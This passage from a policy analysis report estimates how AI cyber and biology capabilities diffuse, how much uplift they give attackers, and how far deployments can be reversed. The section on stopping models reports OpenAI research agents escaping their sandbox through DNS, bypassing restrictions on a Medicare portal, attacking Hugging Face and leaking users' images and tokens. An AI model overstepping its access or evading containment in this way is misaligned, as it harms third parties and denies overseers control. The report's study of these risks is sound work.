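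Distillation is one possible explanation for the gap. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, while Anthropic's safeguards blocked the answers about advanced attacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), from the security company Irregular, suggests that the gap lies less in basic knowledge than in staying reliable through long operations and recovering from setbacks. Both explanations could be right, but they have different implications for how fast the capability spreads. Safeguards on hosted models can slow distillation, whereas reliability may improve as developers train their models for ordinary long tasks.

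Later events are a reason for caution about either obstacle. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, about three months after Kimi K3. It probably uses the same base model with much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across hundreds of kinds of task, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do.

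Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports on Moonshot's in-house test of how well models exploit real software flaws. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3. General training evidently supplied much of the skill, since anyone good at finding and fixing software flaws knows a lot about exploiting them.

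Moonshot's restraint had even less effect on criminals, because they can choose whichever model is best. A rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot, so the restraint lowered the best score available to criminals by at most 4.8 points, rather than 9.5. Any assumption about the lag for a dangerous capability therefore depends partly on how careful the least careful capable developer will be.

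### Cheaper computing and the leaders' advantage

Pilz, Heim and Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why falling training costs may not erase the leaders' advantage. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, more actors can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), but every actor, including the leaders, can also train a better model with the same budget (the performance effect).

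Suppose the same amount of money now buys ten times as much effective computing. A model that cost $1 billion to train now costs $100 million, so several more companies can afford one. But a company that still spends $1 billion gets a model that would once have cost $10 billion, so it stays ahead even as access spreads. Interconnects describes a similar pattern in the market, where closed models continually make new tasks possible and open models are in "perpetual catch-up".

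The biggest spenders will therefore probably encounter a new danger first, and can study it before others have it. Mythos Preview fits this pattern. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues describe as similarly strong at building exploits, arrived about five months later.

The argument supports only a presumption. A follower could find a danger in a field that the leader hasn't trained for, or through a new method that needs little computing. The leader might also come across a danger and fail to recognise it, or keep quiet about it. And once a cheap model can break into a hospital's systems, the leader's better model helps the hospital only if somebody uses it for defence.

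### Using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that permanently preventing a capability from spreading would take increasingly intrusive controls as costs fall. She proposed that governments expect it to spread and use the lag, which she called an adaptation buffer, to strengthen defences. AISI likewise describes the lag as time for cyber defenders to prepare.

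Whether the buffer is long enough depends on the adaptation time, which is how long defenders and institutions need to get ready for the new capability. If they start when it first appears, then:

exposure window = adaptation time − diffusion lag

The exposure window is the period in which many actors have the capability and defences are not yet ready. The ministry's new backups take 12 months to install and test, so a seven-month lag leaves hospitals exposed for five months, and a four-month lag leaves them exposed for eight.

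The ministry can close the window by starting its backups earlier. If it starts when the best models reach a 40-hour time horizon, it has about seven months at the faster growth rate before the first dangerous model appears. If open-weight models lag by another seven months, it has 14 months in all, which is enough. But a four-month lag gives it only 11 months, and the lag doesn't help against criminals who can get around a hosted model's safeguards. The open-weight lag is therefore a poor reason for the ministry to delay its backups.

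Defenders also have to know that the buffer has begun. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer than the published one. The extra time doesn't help a defender such as a hospital unless the company warns someone.

Fasano and colleagues report that defenders given early access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But hospitals benefit only after somebody fixes the flaws and the hospitals install the updates, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. If preparation ends with a published fix, hospitals that are slow to install it may therefore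 be less safe for a while.

### The dangers of concentration

It is also dangerous for only a few actors to have a capability. A company or government far ahead of everyone else could use its AI to gain power, and rivals would have no comparable tools to resist with. Makrehchi sees the most significant risks in concentrated control over computing, data and platforms. He compares this with the Industrial Revolution, when he thinks political tension came more from the concentrated ownership of factories than from the factories themselves.

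Dependence on a few models is a separate problem. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that restricting access makes society more fragile, because many products end up relying on the same few models and share their weaknesses. If forty hospitals used one hosted model to monitor their networks, an outage or a single way of fooling the model could disable all forty defences. Open-weight models avoid part of this problem. As AISI points out, a hospital could run one without sending data to the provider, and the provider couldn't change or withdraw it.

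Defenders already use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, believes that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own. Papadatos has the stronger point about hospitals, at least until they can install new defences much faster. Analysts should still include scenarios in which the leaders misuse the capability or shared systems fail, because otherwise every restriction on access will appear to reduce risk.

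### Counting the actors

More actors mean more chances of misuse. If n actors each have a yearly chance p of misusing a capability seriously, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so in a year is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, for example, five actors give a yearly chance of 0.5%, and 500 give 39%. Over the ministry's 36 months, the chances are 1.5% and 78%. The chance rises only because there are more actors, not because any of them has become more dangerous. The calculation shows why diffusion matters, but two of its premises may well be false.

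One assumption is that each actor's chance of misuse is independent of the others', but actors share tools, copy one another's methods and react to the same events. Suppose that in one year out of ten, somebody circulates a working recipe for an attack, and each actor has a 1% chance of serious misuse that year and none in other years. The average is still 0.1% per actor per year, but with 500 actors the yearly chance of at least one misuse is about 10%, compared with 39% if the actors were independent.

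This is less reassuring than it looks. Dependence doesn't change the average, so the expected number of misuses is 0.5 a year in both cases. But it does bunch the misuses together, so a bad year brings about five. A national response team that can rescue one hospital may not be able to rescue five at once. The ministry asked for an expected number of attacks, which wouldn't show this difference.

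The other premise is that all actors are equally dangerous. Later entrants may have less skill, less money or less interest in doing harm. If the first five actors each have a 0.1% chance and the other 495 have a tenth of that, the yearly total is 5%, rather than the 39% it would be if all 500 had a 0.1% chance. But later entrants could also be more dangerous than the first. Better models make up for some of their lack of skill, and people who seek out a model without safeguards may be unusually motivated, while the first actors to have a capability are often large companies with a lot to lose. If one of the 500 had a 20% chance and everyone else had 0.01%, the total would be 24%, and most of it would come from that one actor.

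Even the number of actors is uncertain, since publishing a model doesn't mean that people will use it. CAISI found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month. If only 50 of 500 possible actors ever ran a model, the yearly chance would be 5%. But download counts are a crude guide, because one criminal can download a model and sell access to hundreds of others.

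Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, when data are this scarce, and that suits the actor count. With p at 0.1%, 50 actors give a probability of 5%, 500 give 39% and 5,000 give more than 99%. A tenfold error in p has almost the same effect as a tenfold error in n, because the result depends mainly on their product. The ministry therefore gains little by refining its count of criminal groups while its estimate of how dangerous each one is could be wrong by a factor of ten.

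## Estimating how far capability turns into harm

How dangerous a criminal group becomes depends on how much more it can do with AI than without it, and on how well and how soon defenders respond. The ministry's list of premises covers both factors. The third premise is that many people stay out of ransomware only because they lack technical skill, and the fifth is that hospitals will not get much better at withstanding attacks.

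### Bottlenecks

A better tool changes little if something else is holding the attacker back. A ransomware attack takes technical skill, a way to collect the ransom without getting caught, and a willingness to risk prison. Advice from a model mostly helps with the technical skill. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient, but thinks it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

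Suppose 1,000 people are tempted to carry out ransomware attacks. One in ten has the skill, one in five could collect a ransom safely, and one in four would risk arrest. If these traits are unrelated, five people have all three, and a model that gave everyone the skill would raise the number to 50. But people may learn hacking and money laundering from the same criminal contacts. If only eight people would risk arrest and could collect a ransom safely, and five of them can already hack, the model adds three attackers. The ministry therefore needs to know how many people lack only the skill. It can learn very little from the total number who lack the skill, which is much larger.

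Bottlenecks limit speed in the same way. If writing code takes 40 of the 100 hours an attack needs, a model that makes coding ten times as fast only cuts the total to 64 hours. Legitimate science seems to have this problem too. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but it helps them less in the laboratory.

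One weakness of the argument is that AI may ease several bottlenecks at once. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. The agent broke into networks, stole data and wrote customised ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. But unskilled criminals could rent ransomware from specialists before AI could write any. The uplift to such a person should therefore be measured against what they could already rent, which makes it smaller than if it were measured against their own skills.

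### Novices in the laboratory

The best way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to work with or without a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of the time with their safety filters switched off.

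Four of the people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%), so the result is consistent with anything from a large hindrance to a 2.6-fold improvement. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that models gave no uplift. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

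*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on biology problems done on computers. The 57 novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). The design was a little weaker than a full randomised trial because ten participants alternated between working with and without models instead of being randomly assigned. That alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

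*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that a lack of practical skill only partly explains the results of the laboratory trial. It re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks, focusing on a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as getting a key part of this step right. But only 29 used a workable plan in their last attempt, often because the models had given the others bad advice. Of those 29, 12 then succeeded at the practical work.

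That is a success rate of 41%, though the people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. An analyst who treated the 2025 result as proof of a permanent practical barrier would probably underestimate the uplift from today's models.

A large uplift in laboratory skill raises the danger less than proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That makes sense if most of what prevents such outbreaks has little to do with laboratory skill.

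### Novices at the keyboard

Hacking involves no physical laboratory work, so a model can help with more of the task. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish, half of them with AI. Most of the measured effects were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

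AI helped the novices mainly at the start. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them enough basic skill and motivation to keep going, without making them better at every later step. *Script Kiddie Uplift* describes a smaller study with a similar result, in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at hacking tasks. Those who had AI-written code got nearly one step further on average, but an extra step matters only if it lets the novice finish the task.

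These findings went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, with simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking. The earlier participants had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025.

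This was not a second trial with novices, and somebody still had to install the agent and restart it when it got stuck. But once an agent can do the whole job, the user's skill matters much less. How well agents perform alone is now better evidence about the ministry's first premise than how much chatbots helped people in 2025.

### From participants to criminals

A trial can show that a tool changed what its participants achieved, but not how many people would try a real attack, or how often. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* adds that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate real-world effects. Trials could understate them because criminals can work for months, pay for help and choose models that don't refuse, whereas half of the RAND participants with AI met refusals. But participants don't risk arrest, and Hong and colleagues gave theirs a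 fully equipped laboratory that a real attacker would have to build, which could make trials overstate the effects.

The effect for novices may also not apply to professionals. A skilled gang has less to learn from a model, but it can make better use of what it learns and recognise bad advice. GovAI recommends new kinds of trials with experts, and regular trials every six months. Even a six-month interval would have been slow for the RAND trial, because agents could solve its challenges about three months after it ended.

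An uplift figure is meaningless without a baseline, and omitting the baseline is a common mistake. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly gave people one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and asked them to make a piece of AI training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is a 1.8-fold speed-up. If, for illustration, Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast as they would be without AI, it would be correct to report Fable 5's speed-up as either 1.8-fold over Opus 4.6 or 3.6-fold over no AI.

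The ministry's baseline is a world in which attackers keep the AI tools of December 2026. A trial that compares two models, like METR's, is therefore closer to the ministry's question than one that compares a model with the internet. The ministry should also ask for the success rates behind any ratio, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% and a rise from 20% to 80% are both fourfold but would have very different effects on its hospitals.

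### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Trials can't cover models that don't exist yet or attacks that nobody can safely rehearse. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published an attempt to fill the gap with a quantified model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated yearly losses for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Once they had chosen the scenarios, they worked in five steps:

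1. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. They kept only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack.
2. They set baseline values, without useful AI, for the four quantities in their general methodology: attackers, attempts, chances of success and damage.
3. They linked each quantity to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards.
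4. They asked experts what each quantity would become if AI could solve a given benchmark task. An expert who gives attackers a 30% chance of getting into a network without AI might say 40% for a middling task and 55% for the hardest one (illustrative figures).
5. They drew values at random from the experts' ranges, many times over, and combined them into a distribution of losses.

The fourth step turns benchmark results into probabilities. It relies entirely on judgement, because nobody has data connecting Cybench scores to the success of real break-ins. Covering a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, took 50 estimates per round from each of nine human experts. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts, and one human checked the results.

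AI models from autumn 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. The estimated risk rose further for a hypothetical AI that could solve everything in both benchmarks. No single quantity explained the increases across scenarios. Sperisen and colleagues think hacking challenges of this kind may soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish between models, so the AI that attackers can now get is probably closer to the hypothetical one than to the models of 2025.

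In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell for two reasons. The simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. They also often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very large losses that raise an average. Because this second reason is a statistical artifact, the falls are weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

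The simulated experts also seem to have been cautious in general. In the one scenario that both groups judged, the human experts estimated a larger increase in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. Small disagreements compound because the four quantities are multiplied together. If an analyst overestimates all four by 20%, the total is about twice as high as it should be (1.2⁴ = 2.07). Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The ministry has a further reason not to use them, because their baseline is a world without useful AI and their uplift therefore includes increases that the ministry's records already contain.

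They also left out new defences, reasoning that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That simplification is reasonable for the next few months, but over 36 months it becomes another common mistake, because it assumes that attackers improve every year while defenders do not improve at all.

### When the same AI helps the defender

The best-known theory of this question comes from *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), in which Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their simple models of invasions and of attacks on software flaws, extra investment favours the attacker when both sides have invested little and the defender when both have invested a lot.

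A simplified calculation shows why this could happen with software. Suppose a hospital's software has N hidden flaws, and attackers and defenders use equally good AI, so that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability q. A hospital installs a share s of the resulting fixes before an attack. Then:

usable flaws = N × q × (1 − s × q)

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws out of 100 if the hospital installs every fix in time | If it installs half of them in time |
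|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | about 10 |
| 50% | 25 | about 38 |
| 90% | 9 | about 50 |

If the hospital installs every fix in time, better AI raises its risk at first and then lowers it, because defenders eventually find nearly every flaw that attackers find. If it installs half or fewer, its risk keeps rising as AI improves. The same capability can therefore help a large software company and harm a hospital that runs the company's products. The calculation leaves out a lot, including that one flaw may be enough for a break-in and that attackers can also use stolen passwords. But it suggests that the ministry should care at least as much about how fast its hospitals install fixes as about how good defenders' AI becomes.

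Defenders have some advantages, such as being able to search their own systems openly and with full access before anyone attacks. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used models to look for mistakes in how the institute's own cloud systems were set up. But NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that mistakes are more serious for defenders. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can try another, but a hospital's agent could harm a patient by disconnecting the wrong machine.

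Attackers also respond to defences. Murray and colleagues note that Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to lock victims' data as well as steal it, now increasingly just steals it, which backups don't prevent. Such an attack might not count as serious under the ministry's definition, because clinical systems would keep running, even though criminals would have patients' records.

### The autumn of 2026

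By late 2026 defenders were finding and fixing software flaws rapidly. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* on 3 November that the Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC's experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, but its chief executive warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

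Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining AI hacking tools, originally meant for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to company-run ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The two statements are compatible because the number of attacks can rise without keeping pace with the number of newly discovered flaws. Also, the NCSC post behind the second report, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerned weaknesses that were already well known.

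The agency saw faster, larger and more persistent attacks at lower cost, but no new kinds of weakness. CyberScoop's report on the post, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), adds the agency's view that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. That is encouraging for hospitals that follow good practice. Among the rest, attackers can now try many more targets, including ones that used to be safe only because nobody got around to them. This also suggests that the number of attempts per attacker may matter more than it did in the estimates from Murray and colleagues' simulated experts, where it was never the main reason for a change in risk.

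The advice may already need updating. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It told organisations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. A test network differs from a hospital's, but the result makes the ministry's first premise more likely to be true and weakens any forecast that assumes attackers will exploit only well-known weaknesses.

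According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is nearly eight times as many per day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but one attack on a shared supplier can produce reports from dozens of its customers, and publicity can make organisations report more. An analyst would want to know how many separate attacks there were before using this rise in a forecast.

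In November a string of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), found that neither the government nor the companies had evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. But AI contributed indirectly to at least one of them. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to hurried patching, as organisations race to fix the many flaws AI has found.

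It would be wrong to count these outages as AI attacks, but the ministry's decision should still take into account the harm done by hurried defence. If a hospital rushes out a faulty fix and loses its systems for two days, its patients are no better off than if an attack had caused the outage.

An attack that involved AI might have happened without it. Suppose the ministry expected 30 serious attacks in a year and saw 36, 27 of which involved AI. If nothing else changed, AI added about six attacks. The other 21 AI-assisted attacks would probably have happened anyway, with criminals writing their own emails. The ministry should therefore compare the total with its baseline and treat the use of AI only as a clue to the cause.

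### How long hospitals need

The ministry's 12 months for new backups is an estimate that depends on staff. Suppose it has 60 hospitals and five teams of engineers, and each team needs a month per hospital. The work then takes 12 months, but the teams can't start until the ministry has run a tender and signed a contract, which takes another six. It can spend four of those six months hiring the teams. In general:

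adaptation time = the longer of procurement and hiring + (hospitals × months per hospital ÷ teams)

With these illustrative figures, the result is 18 months instead of 12. If the ministry waits for the first dangerous model and open-weight models catch up seven months later, hospitals are exposed for 11 months instead of five. Starting when the best models reach a 40-hour time horizon is no longer early enough, because that leaves only 14 months at the faster rate of growth.

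If the ministry starts in December 2026, it finishes in June 2028, only one month before criminals can expect an open-weight equivalent at that rate. Doubling the teams to ten would cut installation to six months, but if finding them all takes eight months, the total only falls to 14 months. With the original five teams, running the tender before making the final decision would save up to two months, because hiring takes only four, and it would cost little if the ministry then decided not to buy.

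Patching is different because new updates keep arriving. Suppose a hospital's staff can test and install 20 updates a month and 15 arrive, so they keep up. If AI-driven discovery doubles the arrivals to 30, the backlog grows by ten a month and reaches 120 after a year. The hospital can't catch up, and so has no adaptation time to estimate, until it hires people, automates the work or has less to patch. The problem is smaller if suppliers put many fixes into one update, and larger if staff have to test each update against old medical equipment. Taking systems off the internet helps immediately because their fixes become less urgent.

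If institutions move as slowly as the normal-technology view expects, they therefore have a reason to begin early. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. An 18-month programme that starts a year from now would finish six months after that period ends.

The forecast must also separate the ministry's own decision from everyone else's. Suppose the new backups prevent a day-long outage in 40% of the attacks that would otherwise cause one. If the ministry spreads the work over its ordinary budgets, half of the hospitals have backups by December 2029, and the share of attempts that cause serious harm falls to 80% of today's level. With twice as many attackers, serious attacks rise by 60%, so the ministry should pay for all the backups at once. If it does, every hospital has backups by then, the share falls to 60%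 of today's level, and serious attacks rise by only 20%.

An analyst who used that 20% in the forecast would conclude that the threat was too small to justify paying early, but the threat is that small only if the ministry pays. The fifth premise should therefore include the defences hospitals will have under ordinary budgets but exclude those that depend on the decision the forecast is meant to inform.

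## Judging what can be undone after deployment

Backups limit the damage from an attack that gets through. In theory, withdrawing the AI system the attackers are using could also limit it. How well that works depends on reversibility, which is how far, how fast and at what cost people can undo a deployment or its effects.

A developer's ability to switch a model off does not make its release fully reversible. A release has four results that somebody might want to undo: people gain access to the model, some of them may get copies of it, users come to depend on it, and some people may suffer harm. Suppose a company shuts down a hosted model after a gang uses it to extort hospitals. The gang loses access within the hour, but it keeps the patient records it has stolen and the malware the model wrote. Honest customers also lose a tool they had built into their work.

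| Result of a release | Who can reverse it | How fast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | The developer, sometimes on a regulator's orders | Seconds to days after a decision | Lost service and income |
| Copies of the model | Only the people who hold them | In practice never, once the copies are public | Intrusive searches, with little chance of finding every copy |
| Dependence on the model | Users and their employers | Months to years | Retraining staff and changing suppliers |
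| Harm | Victims, public bodies and sometimes the developer | Minutes for a leaked password, never for a death | Repair and compensation |

An analyst who writes "the developer can withdraw the model if something goes wrong" is only making an assumption about access. The other three results need separate assumptions.

### Stopping a model that nobody outside can use

Access is easiest to end when a model has no outside users, as in OpenAI's pause of autumn 2026. On 20 September, an unreleased research model that should have had no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. It used a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. Radar Digital's *OpenAI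 resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

The pause affected no customers, so its main drawback was delay. OpenAI also gave up the model involved and planned to train a new one from scratch, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

Even under these conditions, the automatic emergency stop failed. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the model kept running for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

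OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for preventing this. The system connects all the jobs in which the company's research models produce output, and it halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, the models stop too. That is a sensible default, because otherwise people might not notice the fault until they needed to stop the models.

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act. If the system had worked as described on 20 September, and the person who acknowledged the alert had decided at once, the model would have run for up to about 19 minutes, nearly all before the decision. Detection can take much longer. TechSpot also reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and that the authorities learned of it only in September. An analyst should therefore ask how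 long it takes from the start of a problem to the end of the model's activity, because the advertised stopping time may be a tiny part of that.

Resuming training after a pause is also weak evidence that the problem is gone. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It announced stronger controls on 18 August, and the next escape came 33 days later. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. The analyst should therefore give each repair some chance of failing, which keeps the estimated risk above zero when training resumes.

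These measures apply to a model in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. How quickly a company can stop its research models doesn't show how quickly it could withdraw a public product.

### Suspending part of a service

In November 2026, Waymo suspended freeway rides in its driverless taxis, which were already carrying passengers. On 5 November, three of them drove into a closed construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo stopped offering freeway rides the same day everywhere it had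 sold them, including outside California.

The suspension was narrow. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that rides on city streets continued and that freeway testing went on with trained specialists behind the wheel. Passengers could still get across Los Angeles, though more slowly. Few general-purpose AI models have uses that can be separated so cleanly. A developer can block questions about malware, but the programming skill that helps people write malware also helps them repair the software it attacks.

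Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones, and in June it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen cases of its vehicles entering closed zones. It resumed the rides later in the year, before the November incidents. In both the Waymo and OpenAI cases, the operator could stop the activity quickly but took more than one attempt to fix the cause.

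The two cases differ in who decides when the activity can resume. OpenAI set its own conditions and judged when it had met them. Waymo must satisfy the Department of Motor Vehicles that its corrections work, and the department has set no date. Requiring outside approval makes a hasty restart less likely but can keep a safe service closed for longer than necessary. An analyst who assumes that a developer will withdraw a dangerous model should therefore also say who would have to approve its return.

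### Copies, dependence and harm

Nobody could do with a published model what Waymo did with its freeway rides. If researchers discovered a serious danger in Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, websites could delete the files and Moonshot could warn people not to use them. These steps would reduce new downloads, but anyone who already had the weights could keep running them on a private computer. The developer therefore has to take its precautions before publication, as Moonshot did when it removed cyberattack material.

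Copies of a hosted model can also remain after it is withdrawn, if someone has stolen or distilled it. Even if no one has, an open-weight model may match its capabilities within months, so withdrawing the hosted model may protect the ministry's hospitals only until then.

The danger from a permanent copy of a model can shrink or grow over time. A model that can break into a hospital's computers in 2027 may be of little use against the same hospital in 2030 if engineers have fixed the flaws the model exploited. But people can also train the copy further or give it better tools, so it may become more dangerous than it was at release. Analysts need to compare how fast users can improve an old model with how fast potential victims improve their defences.

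Users' dependence on a model can make its developer unwilling to withdraw it, even when the developer has a working way to do so. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a popular model in its ChatGPT service, with GPT-5. Many users were attached to the old model and protested, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI might have kept GPT-4o offline if it had withdrawn the model because of a serious danger rather than to make way for a newer product. Still, a developer that expects an outcry may wait for stronger evidence of harm before withdrawing a model.

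In a hospital, the loss could be more serious than disappointment. Suppose a fifth of the nurses leave each year, and all their replacements have only ever worked with an AI system that drafts notes and checks doses. After three years, 51% of the nurses have worked without it (0.8³), and after ten years only 11% have. Switching the system off becomes harder every year, even though nobody has decided to make it permanent. Regular practice without the system would prevent much of this, though it would make some shifts slower.

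Some kinds of harm can be repaired and others can't. TechSpot reports that one of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The token's owner can cancel it, which makes the leaked copy useless. Kahn reports that OpenAI agents also leaked ChatGPT users' private images to the internet, and nobody can recall copies that strangers have saved. A ransomware attack on a hospital can cause both kinds of harm, since the hospital can restore locked records from a backup but can't make published records secret again.

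### What the ability to withdraw is worth

Two economics papers from 1974 explain why an irreversible decision needs a stricter test than a reversible one, even when the people deciding are not averse to risk. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when its value is uncertain. People who preserve the area can still develop it later, but they can't undo development. Preserving it has an extra value, now often called option value, because it leaves people free to use what they learn in the meantime. Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will choose irreversible projects too often.

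A small example with invented figures shows how this applies to an AI release. There are two periods. Releasing a model earns society 10 in each period, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it also costs 150 in each period. The expected value of a release in the first period is:

10 − 0.1 × 150 = −5

If nobody can withdraw the model, the same thing happens in the second period and the total is −10. Now suppose that the first period reveals whether the model is dangerous, and that the developer can then withdraw it at no cost. In the second period there is a 90% chance of earning 10 and a 10% chance of earning nothing, so the total is:

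−5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4

The developer could instead wait one period and then decide. If testing alone can reveal the danger, the developer releases the model in the second period only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If only a release would reveal the danger, the developer learns nothing by waiting. Releasing the model would still have an expected value of −5, so it is better not to release it, and waiting is worth 0.

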